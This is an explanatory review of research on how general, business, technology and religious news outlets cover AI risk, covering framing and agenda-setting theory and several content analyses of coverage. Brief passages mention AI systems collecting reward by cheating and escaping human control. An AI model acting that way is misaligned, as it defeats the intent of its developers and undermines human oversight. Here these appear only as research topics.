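# How news outlets cover AI risk and what their audiences learn from it

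## What counts as AI risk, and how news could shape beliefs about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk means any harm that AI causes now or might cause later, from a biased hiring decision or a lost job to human extinction. This is more than one newsroom can cover. Business reporters may care most about how a new system affects profits, while the editors of a church magazine may care most about how it affects human dignity. If each kind of outlet covers its own part of the subject, and people stick to one kind, they could learn about only some of the risks and not know which ones they have missed. Testing whether this happens requires some terms from AI research and media studies.

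### The range of harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, into three groups. It was written for policymakers with guidance from more than 100 experts, some of them nominated by governments. The first group, malicious use, includes scams, blackmail, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The second, malfunctions, ranges from unreliable answers to loss of control, where people can no longer steer or stop a system. The third, systemic risks, comes from wide use of AI, even if every system works as intended, and includes disruption of the labour market and a weakening of people's ability to decide things for themselves.

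Of the harms on this list, fraud and fake intimate images are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. Some of the others are still uncertain but would be severe if they happened.

The list also changes between editions. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those four topics to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. A reporter who used the 2026 edition as a checklist would therefore miss an algorithm that wrongly rejects a loan applicant, which is as much an AI risk as a cyberattack.

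The most severe kind of AI risk is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. It is only one part of AI risk, but much of the disagreement among researchers is about how much attention it deserves.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, work on AI risk mostly separately. AI safety researchers work on keeping advanced AI systems under control and preventing severe accidents and misuse. AI ethics researchers work on fairness, rights, accountability and the harms AI already causes people.

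AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from collecting its reward by cheating. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, gave the field a moral reason to put existential risk first. AI ethics came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system does harm, a safety researcher will often look for a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to look at the inequities in the data and the institution behind the system, and to ask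 whose interests the objective served.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 about safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. This result depends heavily on how the papers are labeled, though. A paper counts as "pure" only if all its matching keywords come from one field, and by a similar rule 51% of the authors with two or more papers count as mixed. So researchers mostly write with others in their own field, but many use some of the other field's vocabulary.

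The disagreement became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures and a great deal of press coverage. Other researchers who work on the harms of AI criticised it sharply, including for distracting from present harms with talk of extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, note that the tension was already years old and media attention made it more visible.

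They think the picture of two camps is a caricature, though one with some basis. People on the safety side generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond anyone's control, while people on the ethics side think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. They trace many smaller disputes to this one. But both groups want stronger regulation and doubt that technology companies are committed to behaving responsibly. Other disagreements cut across the camps, such as whether intelligence can be put on a single scale, or whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction.

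Even the names "safety" and "ethics" are misleading, because a person arrested because of a biased system has a safety problem in the ordinary sense, and the duty to protect future generations is an ethical question. A commentary on Schneier on Security, security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, describes vocabulary as part of the dispute, with one faction talking of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and other factions besides. A headline writer who picks one of these words may unintentionally adopt that faction's view of the problem.

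Research on AI safety covers much more than existential risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are familiar engineering problems. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk misleads the public about what safety researchers do, and turns people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, so existential risk probably makes up a larger share of safety work than the review suggests.

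In a later paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways in which the communities deal with their differences. The communities can try to discredit each other, refuse to discuss the matter, share conferences while pursuing separate agendas, or openly set out where they disagree and work together where they don't. The paper calls this last approach critical bridging and proposes it as a way forward.

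Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for bridging AI ethics and AI safety by starting from problems that both sides already study, a more modest aim than joining the two communities or reconciling their worldviews. To find these problems, they compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and identified seven shared areas of risk, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and systems whose workings nobody can explain. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails them, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure, and work toward one goal could help with the other. Large areas still don't overlap. For example, ethics researchers often design their studies together with the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do.

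In their proposal, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the hardest problems for later, namely clashes of moral outlook and cases where the two sides recommend incompatible measures. They concede that confrontation may sometimes be more useful than compromise. They also describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention, which news coverage can influence.

### Four kinds of outlet

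General news organisations, such as the BBC, *The New York Times* and the Associated Press, cover public affairs for everyone. The business press, such as the *Financial Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg, writes mainly for investors and managers. The technology press, such as *Wired*, *The Verge* and *MIT Technology Review*, has readers who follow the industry and its products closely. Religious outlets, such as *Christianity Today*, the *National Catholic Reporter* and Religion News Service, report on faith communities or write for them.

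Types of news outlet overlap. *The Wall Street Journal* has technology reporters who cover the same AI companies as reporters at *Wired*, and general newspapers have business pages. Religion News Service sells its stories to general newspapers, so someone who has never read a religious magazine may still come across its report of what bishops think about AI. A researcher who sorts articles by publication will therefore get somewhat different results from one who sorts them by section or author.

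### How coverage might affect beliefs

Three ideas from the social sciences describe what news could do to an audience. All three are older than the current argument about AI.

A news story's frame is what it treats as the problem, the cause, the people responsible and the remedy. *Framing* (Entman, 2015), an essay first published in 1993, explains framing as selection and salience, meaning that the writer picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them easier to notice and remember. Its main example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

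Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous medical advice. Two reporters could get every fact right and still present different causes and remedies. One might write about a careless company that regulators ought to punish, while the other might write about waiting lists so long that patients turn to chatbots, and call for more doctors.

What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it contains. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Given a choice between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a gamble with the same average result, 72% chose the certain programme. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, only 22% chose it.

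Entman adds two cautions that apply to research on AI coverage. Finding a frame in an article does not prove that the frame affected anyone, because readers bring frames of their own. A researcher who only counts positive and negative statements can also misjudge an article badly, because a statement in the headline carries more weight than one near the end.

Agenda setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important, as distinct from their opinions on those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems worried them most, and compared the answers with the space and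 airtime that nine news sources had given to each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of .967 out of a possible 1.

This famous correlation is limited evidence that the media influenced which issues voters thought important. It compares voters as a group with the combined output of the media, over only five main issues, and it cannot show who influenced whom. Editors might have followed voters' concerns, or both might have followed the candidates. McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that the correlations did not prove the effect.

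Applied to AI, the idea predicts that a month of front-page stories about automation would lead more people to name it among the country's main problems, but not whether they would fear or welcome it. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how the field later expanded from the prominence of issues to the prominence of particular attributes of an issue, which brought it closer to framing. This wider version suits AI better because two audiences could both rank AI high among their worries while one is thinking of job losses and the other of machines out of control.

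The Chapel Hill study also has some bearing on divided coverage, in which different kinds of outlet cover different parts of one subject. Outlets of the same type agreed most about what mattered, and McCombs and Shaw thought the wire services contributed to this agreement. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of voters with a preferred candidate were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own side. These voters lived in one town with few news sources, so the result may not apply to an audience with thousands to choose from.

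The theory of the social amplification of risk was developed to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause an uproar while serious ones leave people calm. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) contrast the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was unlikely to kill anyone yet set back the nuclear industry worldwide, with the weak public response to indoor radon and smoking. They attribute the difference to the scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies and circles of friends who pass information to the public, and who act as "stations" that strengthen some signals and weaken others. Heavy coverage, drama and open disputes among experts tend to strengthen a signal. People then act on what they have heard, and the effects spread to other companies and technologies.

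One of their examples of a strong signal is an official who resigns "in conscience", because people infer that the managers are hiding something. Similarly, a researcher might leave an AI company and tell reporters that it neglects safety. Even if no one had been hurt, the story could run for a week, legislators could call a hearing, and companies that never employed the researcher could have to answer questions too.

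Kasperson and colleagues offered their framework as a guide for research and made no firm predictions. The framework is also harder to apply to AI than to radon, because amplification means a departure from expert assessments of a hazard, and experts disagree about the most serious AI risks. It therefore can't show whether an alarming story about loss of control is an exaggeration or a fair warning.

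### From divided coverage to a partial picture

The claim that divided coverage leaves the public with a partial picture depends on four other claims, and researchers can test each of them.

1. **Outlets differ in what they report.** The evidence comes from content analysis, in which researchers sample articles and sort them by fixed rules, by hand or with software, and from close comparison of how several outlets covered the same event. Studies of newsrooms help to explain the differences that turn up.
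2. **People use only one kind of outlet.** Articles reveal nothing about this. It takes audience data: records of which sites people visit, surveys of where they get their news, and measures of audience overlap, the share of people who use both of two given outlets.
3. **What they read changes what they believe.** Opinion polls can show that the readers of two outlets hold different views, but people also choose outlets that suit the views they already have. A survey experiment gets around this by showing different texts to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. It usually measures the effect of a single text soon after reading, which is a long way from years of habit.
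4. **Nothing else fills the gap.** Someone who reads only the business press may still hear about biased algorithms from a friend or a wire story, or find out what a chatbot gets wrong by using one at work. Polls on what people know, and on where they learned it, bear on this link. It is the hardest to establish, because a researcher would have to rule out every other source.

The claim depends on all four conditions, and each is a matter of degree. Suppose that one adult in ten relies on a single kind of outlet, and that its coverage shifts the beliefs of one in ten of those people. The coverage then shifts the beliefs of one adult in a hundred, before any correction from friends, wire stories and experience at work. Large differences between outlets can therefore have a very small effect on the public.

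## What article counts show about general news coverage

Of the four conditions, the claim that outlets differ in what they report is the easiest to test, because anyone can count archived articles. Researchers have been counting articles about AI for years, and their results seem to conflict and depend a lot on how they counted. Some describe the coverage as led by industry and mostly favourable to the technology, while others describe it as cautious or even gloomy.

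### How a content analysis works

A researcher picks some outlets and a period, then searches an archive for a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The search always brings in unrelated articles, since the letters "AI" also appear in Air India, in reporters' initials and in the French for "I have". Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, began with 48,201 articles from twelve English-language news organisations. They used a language model to identify the three central topics of each article and kept the 8,924 where AI was one of the three. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, searched only for the full phrase and still excluded 1,006 of their 2,594 articles because those mentioned AI without taking any view of it, such as by noting that a company works in the field.

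Next the researcher writes a codebook, a set of rules for sorting the articles, and trains people to apply it. Several of these coders read some of the same articles, which lets the researcher measure how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders sort 100 articles into "positive" and "negative" and agree on 80. By guessing they would have agreed on about 50. The usual measures correct for this:

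score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A score of 1 means perfect agreement between coders, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. Zai and colleagues' eleven coders reached 0.70 when they identified an article's frames and 0.72 when they identified who was speaking. The coders in Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), *Disappointment or hype?*, answered more concrete questions, such as whether an article mentions a benefit, and generally scored above 0.80. These scores show that the coders understood the rules in the same way, but not that readers would notice the same things.

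Hand coding is slow, so studies with many thousands of articles use software. Older programs count words from a list or group words that tend to occur together. In newer studies, researchers use a language model to answer a question about each article, then compare a sample of its answers with those of human coders. Recall is the share of true cases the model finds, and precision is the share of its reported cases that are true. The commonly used F1 score combines the two, with 1 as the best possible result. A model with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 would inflate the total, reporting 1.5 times as many cases as there are.

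The researcher must also decide which articles count as coverage of risk. The numbers in this table are invented. Two newspapers each publish 1,000 articles about AI in a year.

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention a risk anywhere | 450 | 250 |
| Articles mainly about a risk | 40 | 120 |

Newspaper A mentions risk in 45% of its AI articles, against 25% for newspaper B, but B gives risk three times as much room when the researcher counts only main subjects. Perhaps A's reporters add a sentence of warning to every product launch, while B's write fewer but longer investigations. Percentages also depend on which articles are included in the total. If 20 of newspaper A's articles mention extinction, that is 2% of its AI coverage but 4.4% of its articles that mention a risk.

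### The early studies

The first counts come from a time when few readers had used a chatbot. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Most articles started from an industry concern, and industry supplied more sources than any other group. The outlets often repeated companies' claims about what AI could do. They presented AI as a commercial matter, which left little room for the idea that governments or the public might have a say.

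Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found much the same in the United States. They collected 2,485 articles from five daily newspapers, published between January 2009 and September 2018, and sampled 399 in proportion to each paper's output. *The New York Times* had published well over half of them, so the results mostly describe that newspaper. Business and the economy was the most common topic by either measure, as the main topic of about 35% of the articles and a topic mentioned in 66%. About 65% of the articles cited someone from a company, and 29% cited a scientist.

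Chuan and colleagues found at least one benefit in 53% of the articles and at least one risk in 48%. They also rated how specific each passage was. Reporters wrote more specifically about misuse, lost jobs and privacy than about any of the benefits, but they tended to be vague about threats to human existence. Ethics came up in 8% of the articles from 2017 and 27% of those from 2018. The trends before 2016 deserve little weight because the sample has only a handful of articles from each of those years (ten from 2014).

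Coverage of ethics increased but had little depth. Most of the articles that Chuan and colleagues studied raised a general worry in the title, introduction or last paragraph without developing it. Leila Ouchchy, Allen Coin and Veljko Dubljević, who studied coverage of AI ethics specifically, were less critical, but their findings are compatible. In *Talking About How We Talk About the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with their university, NC State, about their 2020 paper, they describe the articles as mostly neutral in tone and concerned with practical problems, with recommendations that were "not very specific". Reporters seldom drew on ethical theory, and one of the frameworks they cited most often was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

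### Who speaks, and in what tone

Zai and colleagues studied both questions in eight newspapers, one quality paper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, ending about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coders recorded who put forward each frame in an article. Journalists put forward 63% of the frames, people from business 13%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3%, while ordinary citizens hardly appeared. Of the frames that didn't come from journalists, about a third came from business and slightly fewer from science.

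The most common frame was progress, at 35.5%. This frame covers AI both as a practical help and as a tool that people misuse. Scientific and technical uncertainty followed with 16%, and economic consequences with 13%. Ethics and morality was the least common frame. Within the progress and economic frames, favourable positions clearly outnumbered unfavourable ones.

Zai and colleagues then repeated the analysis with software, and some of the results reversed. The software also ranked progress first, but it found more unfavourable than favourable positions. Politicians became the most frequent speakers, with 33%, and journalists fell to 15%. Zai and colleagues explain that the program looks for names that are the subject of a sentence, so it can count a minister who opens a research centre as a voice in the debate, even if the minister has no view on AI. The difference in tone arises because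 the program misses context. A story about software that detects tumours, for example, contains many negative words though it is good news about AI. Hand coding is the better guide when the two methods disagree on a question like this, so larger studies that measure tone by machine should be treated with some doubt.

Vicsek and colleagues had coders closely read 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. They wanted to know whether these papers spread hype, which they define as grandiose language together with a rise in coverage. They found little hype. Most articles used neither the language of hype nor that of disappointment, and disappointment was the more common of the two. About 90% of the articles dealt mainly with the present. Grand claims usually appeared in a sentence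 or two connected with someone who had a stake in the product.

Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. This positive balance in American press coverage of AI in 2022 depends on one business daily, *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits outweighed costs in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles, compared with 38% at *The New York Times* and 29% at *The Washington Post*. Without the *Journal*, costs outweighed benefits in 46% of the articles and benefits outweighed costs in 34%.

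Sources mattered even more. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% leaned towards benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited no such people. University researchers who were building a system themselves counted as having a stake, and they too were noticeably more positive about their own work. This doesn't prove that the sources set the tone, since a reporter planning a favourable product story will naturally call the company first. Some articles that cited only interested parties still gave more weight to costs. This was true of 38% of such articles in *The New York Times*, usually because the reporter supplied the criticism, and 7% in the *Journal*.

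João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen also reject the charge of hype, on different grounds. They studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first ten months. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring idea they call "open-ended technological inevitability", which means that AI is coming whatever anyone does, though nobody knows where it will lead. All three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change, and all three portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. Magalhães still criticizes the journalists, because he thinks that presenting AI as inevitable serves the large technology companies and that newspapers could have given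 more space to people who want to resist it. This is an interpretation that percentages can't settle, but it raises the possibility that coverage full of worry can still suit the industry, which a count of positive and negative articles would miss.

### Which harms get reported

Two studies by the same team count the kinds of harm that articles report rather than measuring their tone. The larger, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used GDELT, an open database of online news, to find English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers were able to download 42,853 of them, from 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the 16,312 articles (38%) that reported a negative effect of AI and to summarise each effect in a sentence. They sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand and used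 GPT-4o to sort the rest.

About half of the articles that reported a harm (50.6%) described a societal one, mainly economic harm, such as lost jobs, or the use of AI to deceive people, especially in politics. A third (32.9%) described legal and rights-related harms, mainly privacy violations or discrimination. Cognitive harms, such as relying too much on a machine's judgement, appeared in 14.2%, and dangerous or abusive content, such as sexual deepfakes, in 8.3%. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.9%, which surprised the researchers because climate is a politically charged subject.

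This ranking covers only six of the researchers' twelve categories of harm. GPT-4o sorted the harms poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.60, so the researchers reported only the categories for which its recall was at least 0.7. The omitted categories include failures of the AI systems themselves and harms that come from concentrated power. Even among the six reported categories, precision was sometimes only a little above 0.6. The researchers checked the errors and found that GPT-4o had usually assigned another plausible category, though it was plainly wrong for about 15% of the summaries. Errors of this size would not erase the large differences, such as the one between societal and environmental harm, but they might erase a difference of one or two percentage points.

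The second study, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, covers six countries. It uses the same database and the same months as the first, so it is not an independent check. But it sorts harms using the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications into seven groups. GPT-4o sorted harms into these groups much better than into the first study's categories, with an F1 score of 0.90. How AI risks rank in news coverage depends partly on how they are grouped. Environmental damage, which barely appeared in the first study's results, now shares a group with unemployment and inequality, and this group is the largest in the United States and South Africa.

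The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they looked for in the 27-country study and 17.5% in the six-country study, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. Both studies therefore measured the news that people can read for free. Most leading business papers charge for access, so the studies provide little evidence about what those papers' subscribers learn.

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

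In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported a harm. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the articles about AI in the sample. A writer can make the subject look more prominent or more neglected by choosing which percentage to cite. The category includes extinction, loss of control that leads to war, and AI that works against human interests. Because the study counts mentions, an article with one alarming quotation near the end counts as much as an article entirely about existential risk.

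The share varied somewhat by region. It was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa, with North America at 6.7%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harms and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. The most striking figure, 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, means very little because those outlets made up only a marginal part of the sample. Allaham and colleagues give two percentages for them, 23.1% and 61.5%, which would correspond to 3 and 8 articles out of 13.

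The six-country study reports extinction only as part of a broader category, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which also includes ordinary malfunctions. That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles on harms and 21.4% of Israeli ones, but these figures do not show how many articles mentioned extinction.

Older samples contain even less about existential risk. Vicsek and colleagues found that only "a few" of their 208 articles from 2021 and 2022 mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly ever appeared. Chuan and colleagues found that 34 of their 399 articles from 2009 to 2018 were mainly about threats from AI, but that category is not specific to extinction.

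On this evidence, stories about the end of the world did not crowd out everyday harms in general news outlets, at least up to October 2024. But averages over long periods hide short bursts of coverage. The 27-country study covers 34 months, including March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, and several weeks of heavy coverage would barely change the total. Someone who followed the news only in such weeks could have formed a very different impression.

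### Differences by country

The six-country study gives the most detailed comparison. For four of the seven groups, the table shows the percentage of each country's articles on AI harms that mentioned that group.

| Harm | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
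| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

South African outlets wrote much more about inequality, jobs and the environment than Israeli ones did, and Indian outlets wrote the least about discrimination. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain some of these differences, but say they lack the local expertise to be sure. The sample covers only English-language outlets, which serve only part of the public in India, Israel and South Africa. American, British and Australian outlets were similar, differing by less than three points on socioeconomic harm and by about one point on discrimination.

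Piper and Pearman compared the tone of AI coverage across a wider range of regions. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They added 4,000 articles from the same search that did not focus on AI, for a total of 12,924. Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, to summarize the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. They then grouped some of the keywords under caution (such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability") and others under innovation (such as "growth" and "opportunity").

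North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. Of the North American articles about AI, 33.1% were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere. But the share was even higher among the North American comparison articles, at 40.8%, also well above the other regions. When Piper and Pearman controlled for negative tone, the gap in caution shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that the extra caution mostly reflects the general negativity of North American news, which leaves only a small part unexplained.

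The finding that North American papers were more cautious than the others stands, but this explanation for it is less secure. The paper's appendix shows that Piper and Pearman asked the language models how a story represents AI, not how gloomy the story is as a whole. The comparison articles came from a search for "AI", so some of them mention it in passing. If the models answered the question as written, the negativity that Piper and Pearman subtract is partly negativity about AI, which is close to what they set out to explain.

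The measure of caution is also broad. "Trust", "security" and "responsibility" all count, so a positive article about software that protects bank accounts could be classed as cautious. The two models often produced different keywords for the same set of articles, though human readers judged most of the keywords from both at least moderately relevant. Two newspapers represent China, and one of them, *China Daily*, is state-owned, so comparing it with *The Washington Post* measures differences in the freedom to criticise as well as any difference in national attitudes to AI.

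### Differences by political leaning

Brennen and colleagues found that in Britain in 2018, right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. Mikyung Chang of Korea University found a similar split in South Korea (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*). Chang compared 584 articles that the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* and the progressive *Hankyoreh* published in the seven months after ChatGPT's release. *Chosun Ilbo* wrote mostly about growth and technical progress, and *Hankyoreh* wrote more often about ethical problems and risks. With only one newspaper on each side, the study can't separate the effect of politics from the habits of two newsrooms. The American sample has the same problem, because *The Wall Street Journal* is both further right than the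 other two papers and more focused on business.

In the American part of the six-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned some kinds of harm less often than left-leaning outlets did, and others more often. Allaham and colleagues sorted 69 outlets using Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates the politics of news sources. Outlets on the right mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7% of their articles on AI harms, against 36.7% for outlets on the left. But they more often mentioned malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%).

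Outlets on the right and left often meant different things by the same category of AI risk. For outlets on the right, discrimination meant chatbots biased against conservatives, or an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. For outlets on the left, it meant mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, or the arrest of Porscha Woodruff, a pregnant woman whom a facial recognition system wrongly matched to a crime. Readers of the two groups of outlets might therefore both tell a pollster that they worry about biased AI, but have nearly opposite concerns. Both sides also worried about malicious use, the right about governments using AI to suppress conservative opinion and the left about AI spreading far-right propaganda. On the safety of AI systems, outlets on the left tended to describe flimsy safeguards, while outlets on the right described catastrophe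 and loss of control.

These percentages cover only articles that report some harm, so they show which harms each side writes about, but not which side is more worried about AI overall. The right-wing group is also small, with 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, or roughly 460. Centre-right outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm more often than any other group, at 40.2%, so they didn't share the right-wing group's pattern on economic harm.

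### Industry-led or cautious

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. "Industry-led" describes where stories start and whom reporters quote, while "cautious" describes a story's tone or the lesson it draws. An article can begin with a product launch, quote two executives and still end by expressing doubt. The figures from Vicsek and colleagues suggest that sourcing and tone are connected, since articles without an interested source were much more critical, but the connection is loose enough that both descriptions can be true of the same newspaper.

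Some of these studies use "cautious" as a relative term and others as an absolute one. When Piper and Pearman call North American coverage cautious, they mean more cautious than coverage in China, India and the Middle East. Two thirds of their North American articles about AI were still neutral or positive, which is compatible with the mainly favourable frames that Zai and colleagues found.

Counts of negative articles also combine different kinds of criticism. In the sample of Vicsek and colleagues, the most common drawback, mentioned in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. A sceptical article about a clumsy chatbot and a warning that AI will soon escape human control both count as negative, though they rest on opposite beliefs about the technology. A tally of positive and negative articles is therefore weak evidence of whether readers are hearing about danger.

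The studies' dates explain some of the remaining differences between their findings. Nguyen and Hekman, who compared newspapers with *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, are among those who found that English-language coverage before ChatGPT dwelt more on benefits than on risks. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Málaga, compared headlines in ten European and American newspapers in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The number of headlines rose from 273 to 1,409, while the share that were negative grew by more than half and the share that were positive fell by about a quarter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covered the same twelve months using 5,846 full articles, and Piper and Pearman cite it as evidence that coverage grew more negative. But ChatGPT doesn't explain all of the negative coverage. *The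 New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were already giving more weight to costs than to benefits in the year before the launch, and Chuan and colleagues saw negative articles increase in 2018.

The Málaga study also shows that the choice of outlets can change the result. It combined several features of each headline into an index of "AI anxiety", meant to measure how strongly the headline presented AI as something alien that acts on its own. The index rose by 61% in regional newspapers and fell by 7% in national ones. The size of the rise is uncertain because the parts of the index are only moderately consistent with one another and the regional papers supplied only some of the 273 earlier headlines. But most content analyses take their articles from a few famous national newspapers, especially *The New York Times*, so if regional papers did move in the opposite direction, those studies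 would have missed it.

Some of these papers are much newer than the articles they study. Zai and colleagues published in 2025 and Vicsek and colleagues in 2026, but both cover only the period before ChatGPT's release. The newest articles in the 27-country and six-country studies date from October 2024, and the newest in Piper and Pearman's from September 2024. No count described here covers the two years since then, in which AI systems became far more capable. A later count could use the data Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026) released in *GenAI Governance Framing in Online News (GDELT 2.0, 2022–2026)*, which cover 1.1 million articles about the governance of generative AI (AI that produces text and images) and run into 2026.

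## What the business and technology press report

Most of the articles in these counts come from general newspapers. People who follow AI for their work or investments may read quite different coverage, which researchers have studied much less.

*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) provides the most direct comparison. It compares two newspapers, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, with two technology titles, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, using 3,098 articles from January 2010 to May 2021. The sample ends a year and a half before ChatGPT's release.

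### Two newspapers and two technology titles

The sample consisted of articles that used "AI" or "artificial intelligence" at least twice, or once in the title or short description. *The Guardian* supplied 1,249 articles, *Gizmodo* 701, *Wired* 694 and *The New York Times* 454. A program then weighted the words in each article, giving more weight to words that occurred often in that article and less to words that appeared in many others. "Chess", for example, gets a high weight in an article about chess computers. The program sorted articles with similar weights into 14 groups, and Nguyen and Hekman named each group after its most typical words. They named a group with words such as "car", "driving" and "road" autonomous vehicles.

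They call these groups frames, but the groups are closer to topics. A frame in Entman's sense includes a cause, someone responsible and a remedy, and a list of frequent words contains none of these. The method did work well for sorting articles by topic. Two researchers sorted 210 of the articles by hand, and their sorting matched the program's in 90% of cases.

Nguyen and Hekman searched the articles for phrases that signal four "data risks": biased data or decisions, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and false information such as fake news and deepfakes. About 55% of the articles contained at least one of these phrases. Bias came up in 30% of all articles, surveillance in 24%, cybercrime and cyberwar in 20%, and false information in 9%. The table gives the most common of the four risks in each frame, with the percentage of articles that mentioned it.

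| Frame | Articles | Most common data risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in culture | 691 | Bias, 22.4% |
| Research | 564 | Bias, 30.7% |
| Automated services and products | 298 | Surveillance, 34.6% |
| Governance | 294 | Bias, 69.4% |
| Business and finance | 236 | Bias, 30.1% |
| Technology development | 179 | Cybercrime and cyberwar, 17.9% |
| Entertainment | 130 | Bias, 20.8% |
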